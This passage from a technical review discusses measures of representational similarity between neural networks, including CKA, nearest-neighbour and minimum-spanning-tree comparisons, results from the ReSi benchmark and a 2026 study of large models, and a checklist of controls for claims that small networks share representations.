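Newer work has not identified a clearly best similarity measure. Two of the six tests in the ReSi benchmark are close to the question here. One tests whether a measure can separate networks trained with different amounts of label noise, and the other tests whether it can separate networks that relied on a misleading shortcut to different degrees. The ReSi paper concluded that no measure was consistently best. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, ran the benchmark with a new version of CKA based on nearest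 neighbours. The new version did best on images, ordinary CKA did best on language, and several measures based on local geometry were about equally good on graphs.

Yamins and Nayebi suggest removing the task-irrelevant part of a representation before comparing geometry. They also expect linear prediction from one network to another to track behaviour better than CKA does when the networks are strongly constrained by their task.

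### When to add a neighbourhood measure

A neighbourhood measure is most useful when the inputs are few relative to the width, or when a few directions or extreme inputs dominate CKA. It also suits claims about which inputs a network treats as similar, because it does not require the distances to match.

Comparing nearest neighbours is less useful when all tokens are about equally far apart, since noise then determines which are closest. It also cannot show that modular addition networks share an algorithm if they use different circles, because each number then has different neighbours in the two networks.

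Unlike CKA, neighbourhood measures capture local rather than global structure and ignore exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences. It used the same kind of comparison as Gröger and colleagues, between 204 pairs of large vision and language models. To compare global structure, You, Jang and colleagues connected all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted how many links each pair's trees shared.

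After calibration, this global measure rose with model size much as nearest-neighbour agreement did, and the two correlated at 0.968 across the 204 pairs. You and colleagues then gave less weight to shared links whose relative lengths differed between the models. When a 10% difference in length reduced a link's weight to about 0.39, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. Reducing the weights was bound to lower the scores, but the increase with model size also weakened as the penalty became stricter.

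These results suggest that large models are more alike in which inputs they group together than in how far apart they place them, both locally and globally. It is not yet clear whether this also holds for small networks trained on different tasks. The tree measure would be easy to try because, with 113 tokens, its shuffled score averages only 2/113 (about 2%), lower than the shuffled score for ten nearest neighbours.

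### The minimum for a claim of universality

A claim that small networks trained on different tasks arrive at the same representation needs at least these checks:

1. Choose the layer, the inputs and the similarity measure before looking at the scores, or include the search for the best layers in the shuffle test.
2. Give every network different starting weights and, where possible, its own random sample of the training data.
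3. Report the raw score with the scores for shuffled rows, untrained networks and networks trained on the same task from different seeds. For hidden states, compare one position at a time.
4. Train negative-control networks until they fit their training data as well as the real ones do, and repeat the comparison at least six times with new networks and new random tables.
5. If the inputs or answers are uneven, retrain with different frequencies.
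6. Add a second measure, such as Procrustes or nearest neighbours, and check that no single input determines the result.
7. Test several pairs of tasks, including some that should not lead to the same structure, and treat the pairs as the units.
8. If the claim is about a shared algorithm, intervene on the networks' activity as well.
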